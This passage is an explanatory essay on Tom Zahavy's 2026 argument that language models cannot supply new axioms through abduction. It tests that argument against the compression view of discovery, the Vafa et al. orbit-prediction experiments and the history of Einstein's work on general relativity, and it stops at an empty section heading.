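# Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms

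## What does the paper claim, and in what terms?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers often train it further to reason, use tools and read images. Such models now settle mathematical conjectures that stood open for decades, but in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that they could not supply the axioms of a new theory. Axioms are the basic assumptions from which a theory's other statements follow. Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and he asks whether a modern AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented it.

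Zahavy answers by dividing reasoning into three kinds. He holds that LLMs have mastered induction, which infers a general rule from many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which derives what must follow from given premises. He says they lack abduction, which proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising result. An LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the rest of the theory, but it is "structurally incapable" of the step that produced those assumptions. Zahavy believes Einstein took this step by simulating physical experience in his imagination. He therefore proposes joining language models to world models (learned simulations of an environment), in particular interactive ones that respond to an agent's actions.

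This is a position paper, so it argues for a view, and Zahavy tested no language model for it. His evidence comes from the history of physics and other people's results on AI. His argument could therefore fail if the history is wrong, or if it is right but tells us little about machines. In a note at the end, he says that he has a bachelor's degree in physics and electrical engineering, does not call himself a physicist, and offers no new interpretation of Einstein. He took the central idea from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that logic, rather than new measurements, led to relativity. Zahavy developed the idea while working on AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and a colleague, Oliver Nash, gave him a detailed timeline of Einstein's work.

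### Versions and reception

Zahavy deposited the preprint of *LLMs can't jump* in the PhilSci-Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science, on 28 January 2026. The preprint and the copy on his website are both dated 27 January and name him as sole author. In July the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML lists it with "Position" before the title and repeats the January abstract, including the phrase "structurally incapable". A later listing adds Nash as an author.

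Zahavy's argument seems to have changed somewhat since January. The Decoder's press account, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, credits Zahavy with several points that the January text lacks, including a comparison with Archimedes in his bath. The most important is a distinction between two levels of abduction. At the ordinary level, a reasoner picks the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, and Zahavy concedes that LLMs can do this. At the harder level, the reasoner must invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The January abstract does not concede that LLMs can do the ordinary kind, and states that generative AI "lacks the mechanism for Abduction". The distinction probably comes from a revised text. The quotations from Zahavy below are from the January text.

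Wide press attention came only in late July. Atlantico's *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026) appeared in France on 28 July, and a Chinese article, 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), followed a day later. 爱范儿 reported that an OpenAI model had just proved, in three pages, the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory about half a century old, and that an Anthropic model had helped a mathematician refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. These results probably made it more newsworthy that a DeepMind researcher denied such systems could make the decisive step in science.

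Some coverage attributed his view to DeepMind and broadened it. The French site Numerama advertised Imperatrice's (2026) article on the argument, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, with the line that, according to DeepMind, AI invents absolutely nothing. Zahavy objected to such readings in a post on X, writing that the paper was a personal position and that he expected LLMs to keep making discoveries. His subject was one particular jump, which led Einstein to the equivalence principle that the effects of gravity and uniform acceleration are locally the same. He stood by his position but acknowledged that he might be wrong and that simply scaling up current systems might lead to new inventions in physics.

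That last admission is hard to reconcile with "structurally incapable". If a model fails at a task because it is too small or has had too little training, more of both will help, but they will not cure a structural incapacity. The January text is itself inconsistent on this point, since the "no" in its conclusion applies only to *current* language models.

### Einstein's diagram

The word "jump" comes from a letter Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952, in which he sketched how a science proceeds. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, explain each symbol in the sketch. Experience, E, is at the base. No logical path leads from E to the axioms, A, so scientists reach them by an intuitive jump, J. They then deduce particular statements, S, S′ and S″, from the axioms and test these statements against experience, which completes the loop.

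In general relativity, the axioms (A) include the equivalence principle. One statement deduced from them (S) is the prediction that a massive body deflects passing light. Arthur Eddington tested it against experience (E) years later by measuring the bending of starlight near the Sun. Such testing does not remove the need for the jump to new axioms, because a failed test shows that something among the axioms is wrong but does not supply the replacement.

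What counts as E is not settled. Celik and Al-Hashimi define it as observations, measurements and data. Zahavy takes it to be sense experience, and in his account of Einstein this means something felt, such as weight and falling. The text that an LLM learns from is full of observations and measurements, which count as E under the first definition but not under Zahavy's, so only the first gives the model any E to jump from.

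Zahavy made his figure of the diagram with an image generator, which garbled the axiom symbols. His caption calls this ironic and adds that it shows how hard the jump is to automate. The remark works as a joke, but garbled symbols in a picture are not evidence about whether a language model can propose an axiom.

### Rule, Case and Result

Einstein's sketch shows where the jump happens but not how the reasoning in it works. To describe that reasoning, Zahavy draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who classified inferences by how they arrange a Rule, a Case and a Result. In Zahavy's programming terms, the Rule is a function, the Case is its input, and the Result is its output. Each kind of inference derives one of these from the other two.

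In an example about bread, the Rule is that bread goes hard if it stands uncovered overnight. The Case is that this loaf stood uncovered last night. The Result is that this loaf is hard.

Deduction goes from Rule and Case to Result. Someone who knows the rule and sees the loaf on the counter at bedtime can predict that it will be hard at breakfast. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Zahavy's example is running code to see its output.

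Induction infers a Rule from Cases and Results. For example, someone who leaves bread uncovered on many nights and finds it hard each time concludes that uncovered bread hardens. Zahavy compares this to writing a function that passes a set of unit tests, which pair sample inputs with expected outputs.

Abduction infers a Case from a Rule and a Result. For example, a loaf is surprisingly hard this morning (Result), and uncovered bread goes hard (Rule), so perhaps somebody forgot to cover it (Case). This guess would explain the hard loaf, but it may be wrong, since the baker may have sold an old one.

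That guess adds only one fact about last night, since the rule about bread was there already. The equivalence principle is a general claim about gravity, which makes it a Rule. Zahavy's definition includes it by saying that abduction infers "a Case (or a new Rule)" to explain a surprising Result. His thesis depends on the words in brackets. Without them, abduction would be what a mechanic does on hearing a familiar rattle, and LLMs make guesses of that kind when they suggest why a program has crashed. The bracketed words also appear in the Chinese translation that 冷眸 (2026) published in August in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. That translation may follow a later version of the paper, since the appendix references differ.

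Suppose the loaf spent the night tightly wrapped in the refrigerator and is now hard, although it cannot have dried out. No familiar rule covers this, so no missing fact about last night will explain it. Someone who now proposes a new rule, that cold itself hardens bread, has made an abduction in the bracketed sense. The rule is correct, because starch recrystallises faster at refrigerator temperature.

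But Peirce's formula for abduction, as Zahavy gives it, no longer fits. "Rule + Result → Case" starts from a Rule, whereas here the Rule is the conclusion. It was inferred from a Case, the wrapped loaf in the refrigerator, and a Result, its hardness, which are the inputs Zahavy assigns to induction. Abduction must therefore differ from induction in some other way. One difference is that the inference here starts from one loaf rather than hundreds. Another is that the new rule gives a cause, while an inductive rule may only record a regularity. Zahavy has both differences in mind when he describes abduction as a leap that "invents a cause for a singular phenomenon". But the number of cases is a matter of degree, and the claim that LLMs have mastered induction while wholly lacking abduction requires a sharp border between the two.

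Later papers have pointed out this looseness. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) defines the jump as the abductive move from evidence to a new system of axioms, which keeps the bracket and drops the Case. It also says that the debate is hard to settle without a shared formal definition. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends Zahavy's question to mathematics, but leaves open whether the routes to new mathematical ideas are kinds of abduction in Peirce's sense or only resemble it.

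Zahavy calls the kind of abduction he attributes to Einstein "manipulative abduction", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani. Magnani uses it to mean forming hypotheses by acting on a real or imagined model, or "thinking by doing". In The Decoder's account, the phrase means inventing a cause that has no precedent in language. The first sense describes how someone reasons and the second describes what the reasoning produces, so either can occur without the other. A plumber who finds an ordinary blockage by prodding at the pipes is thinking by doing but invents no new rule, and a theorist might arrive at a new rule by playing with equations. If one phrase covers both senses, it becomes true by definition that new axioms require simulation, which the paper is supposed to establish by argument.

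### How a language model learns

Zahavy's claims about LLMs assume some knowledge of how they learn. Developers first split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program calculates how changing each of the model's many numerical weights would affect the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process on the next stretch. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

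Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score replaces the next-token error. The score might record whether a proof passes a computer check. At every stage, the weights change in response to an error signal, which measures the gap between what the model produced and what it should have produced, or to a score that serves the same purpose. This matters to Zahavy because he thinks Einstein had no such signal to follow.

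### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The axioms of general relativity, above all the equivalence principle, did not come from data. Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly, and the evidence that confirmed Einstein's came later. Zahavy directs this premise against the compression view, on which discovery is the search for a shorter description of one's observations.
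2. Einstein could not have deduced the axioms, because they were themselves the premises.
3. He reached them by simulating physical experience, most famously in his thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating elevator.
4. Language models have no physical experience and no means of simulating it.
5. Therefore language models cannot reach such axioms.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* retells the history in the same order, first the lack of a body of data, then the lack of a deduction, and finally the embodied thought experiment.

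The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as they stand. Premise 3 is about how one physicist reached one set of axioms, while the conclusion is about what any language model can do. To connect them, Zahavy needs a further premise, that *any* reasoner who reaches axioms of this kind must do so through simulated physical experience. In the January text, he makes this step by changing verbs, writing first that Einstein "achieved this via embodied simulation" and a few lines later that the leap "demands" world models. Ruling out induction and deduction does not establish the missing premise, since it shows only that Einstein used some other process. Critics questioned this premise first. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites two earlier replies that question it and adds a counterexample.

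Zahavy loosens the requirement that the simulation be physical. He confines his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics, where the jump is just as necessary, the simulation would range over "the abstract landscape of formal systems". If a mathematician can jump without imagining a falling body, Zahavy needs to explain why a physicist cannot.

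## Why could pattern-finding not have produced general relativity?

Zahavy's premise that Einstein's axioms did not come from data challenges the compression view, which holds that discovery is just the search for shorter descriptions. If that view is right, a system built to find patterns could in principle have arrived at general relativity.

### Discovery as compression

The view's main advocate is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps searching for a shorter computer program that reproduces the whole record. One of his examples is gravity. Suppose someone records the heights of a thousand falling apples every hundredth of a second. Newton's law replaces most of these numbers with a line of code, each apple's starting height, and any small departures from the law.

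Schmidhuber scores a program *p* by its length in bits, *l*(*p*). When the agent replaces an old program with a new one, its reward is

reward = *l*(*p*_old) − *l*(*p*_new),

where both programs reproduce the same observations. Going from 1,000 bits to 800 earns 200, and the agent earns nothing more until it finds a program shorter than 800. The reward is therefore the rate at which observations become easier to describe. A dark room soon earns nothing, because the agent can already describe it in a few bits. A screen of random static earns nothing either, because no program will ever shorten it.

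In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors, assuming that a large error meant there was something to learn. But such an agent would watch static forever, so since 1991 he has rewarded improvement in prediction instead.

In Schmidhuber's framework, the goal is to find the shortest program for a given set of data. No general method does this, so physicists have worked piecemeal, improving on the best known law for some small part of the world. He counts general relativity among these improvements because it "compactly explains many previously unexplained deviations from Newton's predictions".

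### An error close to zero

Zahavy replies that when Einstein began in 1907, there were hardly any deviations from Newton's theory to explain. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost no errors in that theory, and so would have had "no gradient" to push it towards a new theory of space and time.

A gradient is the slope that determines which way a learning system adjusts. Suppose the error is ε and training reduces ε². The slope of ε² with respect to an adjustable number θ is 2ε × dε/dθ, which shrinks along with ε. When ε is zero, the slope is also zero, so training doesn't change the system.

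Zahavy's first example is the equality of two kinds of mass. Inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, *m*_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body accelerates at (*m*_g/*m*ᵢ) × *g*, so lead and wood would fall at different rates if their ratios differed. Newton compared pendulums of different materials and found the same ratio to about one part in a thousand. Zahavy credits Laplace with confirming the equality to one part in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion. At that precision, a lead ball and a wooden ball would be at most a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart after falling 100 metres in a vacuum.

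The last figure is slightly too late to fit the story. Eötvös had reached a precision of about one part in twenty million by 1890, but he and two colleagues made the billionth-level measurements between 1906 and 1909. Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907. He knew that all bodies fall alike, but he recalled in a 1933 lecture in Glasgow that he had not then heard of Eötvös's experiments. This correction helps Zahavy's argument, because measurements Einstein had not seen cannot have led him to the principle.

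Newton's theory gives no reason why inertial and gravitational mass should be equal, but the equality produces no errors, so a system that responds only to errors would have nothing to prompt it to look for an explanation. The missing reason also adds little to the length of a compressor's description, because "*m*ᵢ = *m*_g" is a few symbols long and replaces a separate ratio for every material. Einstein thought that such an exact coincidence needed an explanation, and the equivalence principle gave one.

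Mercury's orbit did differ from what Newton's theory predicted, but only slightly. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, shifts a little on every circuit. Seen from Earth, the shift adds up to about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 5,025 of these come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which moves the direction astronomers measure from, and about 532 come from the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory doesn't account for the remaining 43, which are under 1% of the total and about 7.5% of the shift left after removing the effect of the Earth's wobble. Mercury circles the Sun 415 times a century, covering about 540 million arcseconds, so the discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of the angle it travels.

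An error of that size would barely change a training score averaged over the positions of all the planets. But astronomers knew the figure to within about two arcseconds, so the error was some twenty times larger than the measurement uncertainty. A system that weighed errors against instrument precision would have detected it.

Zahavy dates the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to 1845, when the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was struggling with his tables of Mercury's motion. But Le Verrier announced the unexplained advance in 1859, at 38 arcseconds, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and a planet called Vulcan became the favourite candidate. This was reasonable, because in 1846 he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. By the time Einstein set to work, astronomers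 had repeatedly looked for Vulcan during eclipses, and many preferred to blame a cloud of dust near the Sun, though Zahavy writes as if they still believed in the planet. Mercury was not the only anomaly, since the Moon also strayed from its predicted path, for reasons that later turned out to have little to do with gravity.

In December 1907, within weeks of his idea about falling bodies, Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion. He derived the shift, 43 arcseconds per century, in November 1915, a week before he completed his equations. Zahavy recounts this success, yet he also writes that the data needed to validate the theory did not exist until years after its formulation. The shift was an error signal, and Einstein used it to test his theories. It did not give him the axioms, because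 nothing about it suggests that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

### A hidden planet or a new geometry

Vulcan and general relativity can both account for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but they do it in different ways. An astronomer can choose Vulcan's mass and distance to produce 43, and could equally have chosen them to produce 20 or 90. In general relativity, the extra advance per orbit is

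Δφ = 6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is Newton's constant, *M* the Sun's mass and *c* the speed of light, while *a* and *e* give the size of the orbit and how far it departs from a circle. Astronomers already knew all of these. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits make 43. Since there is nothing to adjust, the agreement is much better evidence for the theory than a tuned planet could be for Vulcan.

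However, the patch gives the shorter description of the evidence available in 1907. Describing a hidden planet takes seven numbers, one for its mass and six for its orbit, or 70 bits at ten bits each. A shorter patch names no cause and only adds an instruction to advance Mercury's perihelion by 43 arcseconds a century, which takes perhaps 15 bits. These counts are rough, but the conclusion does not depend on them. A theory that explains only Mercury's anomaly shortens the description by no more than the length of the patch it replaces, and nobody can write out Einstein's equations, with the definitions of curvature they rely on, in 15 bits or 70.

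A compressor given only the observations available in 1907 would therefore have kept Newton's theory and added a small exception. Schmidhuber's remark about many unexplained deviations fits later evidence better. Under Newton's theory, the bending of starlight, the different rates of clocks at different heights and gravitational waves would each need a separate correction, while general relativity covers them all with the same equations. As far as observations go, compression is a much better explanation of why physicists kept general relativity than of how Einstein came to propose it.

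### When two theories disagree

But Schmidhuber's score counts the length of the laws as well as the corrections needed to match observations, so a theory with no errors can still score worse than a shorter one. Ordinary language model training measures only the error, −log *p*, which is in effect the number of bits needed to encode the next token, and does not count the size of the model. The "no gradient" argument is therefore much stronger against the way LLMs learn than against the compression view.

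Zahavy says that Einstein resolved the contradictions of the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1905 with special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They split a beam of light in two and sent the halves along perpendicular arms and back. As the apparatus turned, they watched the pattern of bright bands that formed where the halves met again. The ether theory predicted that the pattern would shift by 0.4 of the spacing between bands, but they found a shift of less than 0.02 of the spacing.

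Here the error was enormous, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz responded by patching the existing theory. He proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which removed the error and kept the ether.

Special relativity explains the Michelson-Morley experiment, but Einstein reached the theory by another route. His 1905 paper does not name the experiment and mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion only in passing. It opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. Physicists explained the current in the coil one way if the magnet moved and another way if the coil moved, although the current was the same. The historian Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the experiment had played at most a small, indirect part in Einstein's thinking. Zahavy also overstates its result when he calls it "exactly the second postulate",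 which holds that light has the same speed for every uniformly moving observer. The result would equally fit a theory in which the speed of light depends on the speed of its source, because the source moved with the apparatus.

A compressor could have used the magnet and coil as a clue to a new theory, even with no prediction error to reduce. Physics explained the same current one way when the magnet moved and another way when the coil moved, and a shorter theory would use one explanation for both.

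Gravity raised a similar problem after 1905. Newton's law depends on the distance between two bodies at a given instant. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant, so they would also disagree about the force. Zahavy accepts that a conflict between theories prompted Einstein's work, and he thinks an AI could flag such a conflict much as it would flag buggy code. He calls the conflict a "weak signal", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that Einstein had no signal.

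A program that contains both special relativity and Newtonian gravity needs two notions of time and a rule for when to use each. A unified theory could shorten the program by removing this duplication. But Schmidhuber's score does not penalise the contradiction itself. If no observation falls where the two theories disagree, a short instruction to use Newton for gravity and Einstein for everything else is enough to prevent conflicting predictions, so removing the contradiction shortens the program only modestly.

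The conflict also did not determine what should replace Newton's theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström found a much simpler solution in 1912 and 1913, a theory of gravity that obeyed special relativity and needed only a single field in flat spacetime. A compressor trying to resolve the conflict would probably have found something like it first. However, Nordström's theory makes Mercury's perihelion move backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century, which raises the unexplained part from 43 to 50. The conflict and the anomaly together could therefore have led a search beyond both Newton's and Nordström's theories, though this is far from deriving the equivalence principle.

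### Was the theory simple only in retrospect?

Zahavy grants that Einstein could be described as compressing hypotheses instead of data, because he brought inertia and gravity under one principle. Zahavy answers that simplicity is "often a retrospective property". The finished theory is elegant, but before reaching it Einstein tried tensors he later abandoned and equations that were wrong, and non-Euclidean geometry made the theory more complicated before it made it simpler. An AI rewarded for short theories might therefore have settled for Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

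This argument works well against a greedy compressor, which accepts a change only if it immediately shortens the theory. Schmidhuber allows that a learning algorithm can get stuck in this way. But his agent maximises its total expected future reward, so it can accept a longer theory now if it expects that to lead to a much shorter one later. That expectation is hard to form. In 1912 nobody could calculate that curved spacetime would lead to a shorter theory, and the ideal method Schmidhuber cites for choosing actions in such cases cannot be computed in finite time.

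Any other method would face the same difficulty. A physicist who imagines an accelerating elevator still does not know that the resulting theory will be simple, and Einstein needed years to find out. If not knowing this in advance rules out compression as a route to general relativity, it also rules out simulation.

Zahavy probably also exaggerates how much the detour would lengthen the description. The length of a description depends on what the system has already stored. Einstein did not have to invent curved geometry, because Bernhard Riemann had set out its foundations in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a systematic calculus for it by 1901. A language model trained on mathematics already has these and can refer to them in a few symbols, so only their use in a theory of gravity would add much length.

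### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Zahavy has experimental evidence that a network can predict well and still miss the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had 109 million adjustable weights and learned from orbits alone. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

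Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples for this. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they took five samples of the network's force predictions and used symbolic regression to search for the formula that best fit each sample. Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), leaves out distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

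A planet's orbit does not reveal its mass, because inertial and gravitational mass cancel. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, so the strength of the force cannot be worked out from the path alone. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal the masses, but the resulting law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, was still wrong.

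These results support Zahavy's claim that a very small error need not lead a system to the right law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa draws a comparison with Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton. Their models worked about equally well on orbits, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. This suggests that testing both models on tides, comets and falling apples as well as planets could distinguish them. Newton's description of all these observations is much shorter, as the compression view would predict.

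The experiment is less informative about language models, which were trained on text that includes Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received a planet's positions and ten true force values, and had to predict the remaining values without being told they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong. But the sample was small, and all three models are now well out of date.

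An agent that can run its own experiments has a better chance. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated worlds with altered physics, one agent measured how probes accelerated and concluded that gravity in its two-dimensional world weakened as 1/*r* instead of 1/*r*². It justified this with Gauss's law, which relates a force to how its field spreads through space. A judge accepted the force law but gave the explanation only four out of ten. Gauss's law is textbook physics, so the agent applied a known principle to an unfamiliar world and did not need a new axiom.

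The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, dates an experiment of this kind by Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author of the 2025 paper, to July 2026. The article describes an orbital model that produced different wrong laws of gravity for different planetary systems. This matches the July 2025 paper so closely that the date is probably a mistake, and the experiment should not count as a second result. The newspaper also reports a suggestion that evaluators judge AI systems by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as their accuracy, which is close to what Schmidhuber's score does.

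In a follow-up by another group, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated tokens, so the network has to learn which positions lie close together, and it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions it could not compute distances, let alone 1/*r*². They instead supplied coordinates as continuous numbers. They also added small random errors to the inputs during training so the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

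The network still did not arrive at Newton's law. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two successive positions are enough for Newton's law, because they give the planet's place and velocity, but they are too few to fit a whole curve well.

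The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, since a long stretch of orbit averages out noise. A developer who compared the two networks on error alone would have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues obtained Newtonian forces by imposing the two-position limit, which they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also simplified the task by giving every sun the same mass, so that the force on a planet of given mass depended only on its position. Even then, the network did not produce an explicit law, and the researchers found the forces inside it because they knew what to look for.

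## How far can deduction go without new axioms?

A learning system could not have found general relativity just by reducing the errors in Newton's predictions, but it might have derived the theory if someone had supplied Einstein's assumptions. Zahavy concedes as much for a modern LLM given the assumptions of 1915, and he thinks it could plausibly go on to derive Mercury's orbit. Besides spotting contradictions between theories, he says, an AI could discard a mistaken assumption by searching over subsets of the axioms. He lists Einstein's assumptions in an appendix:

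1. The laws of physics take the same form for all observers, including accelerating ones.
2. The equivalence principle holds.
3. Freely falling bodies follow geodesics, the straightest available paths through curved spacetime.
4. The energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity.
5. The source of gravity is the stress-energy tensor, a table that gives the energy density, momentum, pressure and stress at each point.
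6. The field equation generalises Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4π*G*ρ, which relates Newton's gravitational potential φ to the density of matter ρ.
7. For weak, unchanging fields and slow motion, the theory agrees with Newton's.

### Grossmann's near miss

Zahavy's evidence that the rest was largely deduction comes from the years 1912 to 1915. He takes the story from *Einstein for Everyone* by John Norton, a historian of physics at the University of Pittsburgh.

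By the summer of 1912, Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. He had also imagined measuring a spinning disk with rulers. Special relativity shortens the rulers along the rim but not those along a diameter, so more of them fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry allows, which is about 31 one-foot rulers for a disk ten feet across. Einstein concluded that acceleration could involve non-Euclidean geometry, but he did not know the mathematics for it. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, found it in Ricci and Levi-Civita's 1901 article.

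The new theory replaced Newton's single potential with the metric, *g*ᵢₖ. The metric is a table with ten independent entries that converts differences in coordinates into distances and times. Einstein and Grossmann needed an equation that would determine the metric from the matter present.

Einstein's private calculations survive in a notebook that Norton has studied page by page. In it, Einstein wrote down the Riemann tensor, which fully describes curvature, with Grossmann's name beside it. He reduced it to the smaller Ricci tensor, which has ten entries, like the metric. For weak fields, the Ricci tensor contains four terms with second derivatives of the metric. One has the form of Newton's theory, and Einstein wrote beside the other three that they "should vanish".

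He soon found a way to remove them, by using only coordinates that satisfy what physicists now call the harmonic condition. If *h*ᵢₖ is the small difference between the metric and its flat value ηᵢₖ, the condition for weak fields is

Σᵢ ∂(*h*ᵢₖ − ½ηᵢₖ*h*)/∂*x*ᵢ = 0,

where *h* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *h*ᵢₖ, with the appropriate signs. Einstein noted that the result was certain. He then tried a static field such as the Sun's, and assumed that only one entry of the metric, *g*₄₄, would vary from place to place. This entry determines how fast clocks run, so he was assuming that gravity affects clocks but leaves space flat. With every other *h*ᵢₖ equal to zero, the harmonic condition reduces to ∂*h*₄₄/∂*x*ₖ = 0 for each direction in space. Then *h*₄₄ is the same everywhere, and there is no gravity.

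Einstein wrote that the special case was "probably incorrect", and the harmonic condition disappears from the notebook. Norton leaves open whether the clash directly caused this, but he says the assumption was enough to stop Einstein from recovering Newton's theory in the modern way.

In the final theory, the Sun curves space as well as slowing clocks. To first order, the spatial entries of the metric change by as much as *g*₄₄ does. Planets move so slowly compared with light that the spatial part hardly affects their orbits, so the success of Newton's theory gave no reason to think that space near the Sun was flat. The spatial part does, however, double the bending of starlight.

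The notebook then contains two more attempts based on the Riemann tensor. One produced equations that Einstein would return to in November 1915, and historians still disagree about why he first rejected them. The notebook shows that he knew how to restrict the coordinates when comparing his equations with Newton's. According to Physics Today's *Arch and scaffold*, historians long explained the rejection by saying that he and Grossmann did not know this was possible. Most of the historians who edited the notebook think he mistook such a restriction for a law of physics, which would have limited the whole theory to special coordinates. Norton thinks he saw it as a free choice but then mistakenly treated coordinate systems as if they had a reality of their own.

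In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory, known by the first word of its German title, *Entwurf*. In his half, Grossmann introduced the Riemann tensor, reduced it to an expression very close to the modern one, and then said that this expression did not agree with Newton's theory for weak static fields. Einstein instead built equations from the conservation of energy and momentum, agreement with Newton's theory, and his own earlier work on static fields. He got ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning and held only in certain coordinate systems.

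Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the draft theory on Mercury in 1913. *Excerpts from How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (2021) recounts that it gave only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept the theory anyway. The draft also predicted only half the bending of starlight that the final theory does. An expedition to the Crimea might have exposed this fault during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the German astronomer in charge.

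By the autumn of 1915, Einstein had also found that the draft did not extend relativity to rotation and that his argument for its uniqueness failed. He went back to looking for equations that would hold in as many coordinate systems as possible. David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, was working on the same problem. In November, Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week: new equations on the 4th, a correction on the 11th, a derivation of Mercury's 43 arcseconds on the 18th, and the final field equations on the 25th.

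Zahavy calls these years a "grueling, mechanical search". This description fits the long calculations, but not every decision. According to Norton, Einstein relied more and more on mathematical simplicity and naturalness as guides towards the end. No proof required him in 1913 to keep a theory that left most of Mercury's anomaly unexplained, or to give it up in 1915.

### What the field equations say

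Zahavy writes the final result as

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ.

The left side describes the geometry of spacetime. *R*ᵢₖ is the Ricci tensor, *R* is a single number computed from it at each point, and *g*ᵢₖ is the metric. The right side describes matter and energy through the stress-energy tensor, *T*ᵢₖ. The constant κ equals 8π*G*/*c*⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in standard units, so even an enormous amount of matter curves spacetime only slightly. The minus sign comes from a convention for defining curvature.

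The term −½*g*ᵢₖ*R* ensures that the left side always satisfies the same conservation law as energy and momentum. In empty space *T*ᵢₖ is zero, and the equation simplifies to *R*ᵢₖ = 0. The equations of 11 November already had this form in empty space, so Einstein could calculate Mercury's orbit a week before he had the final version.

The mathematician David Lovelock proved in 1971 that there are very few options for the left side of the field equations. In four dimensions, if it contains only the metric and its first and second derivatives, is symmetric and obeys the conservation law, it must be a multiple of Einstein's expression plus a constant times *g*ᵢₖ. Einstein added that second term in 1917, as the cosmological constant. So once someone has chosen the right assumptions, the field equations are close to a theorem, and Zahavy's concession about deriving them is well founded.

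### Could a search have found the mistake?

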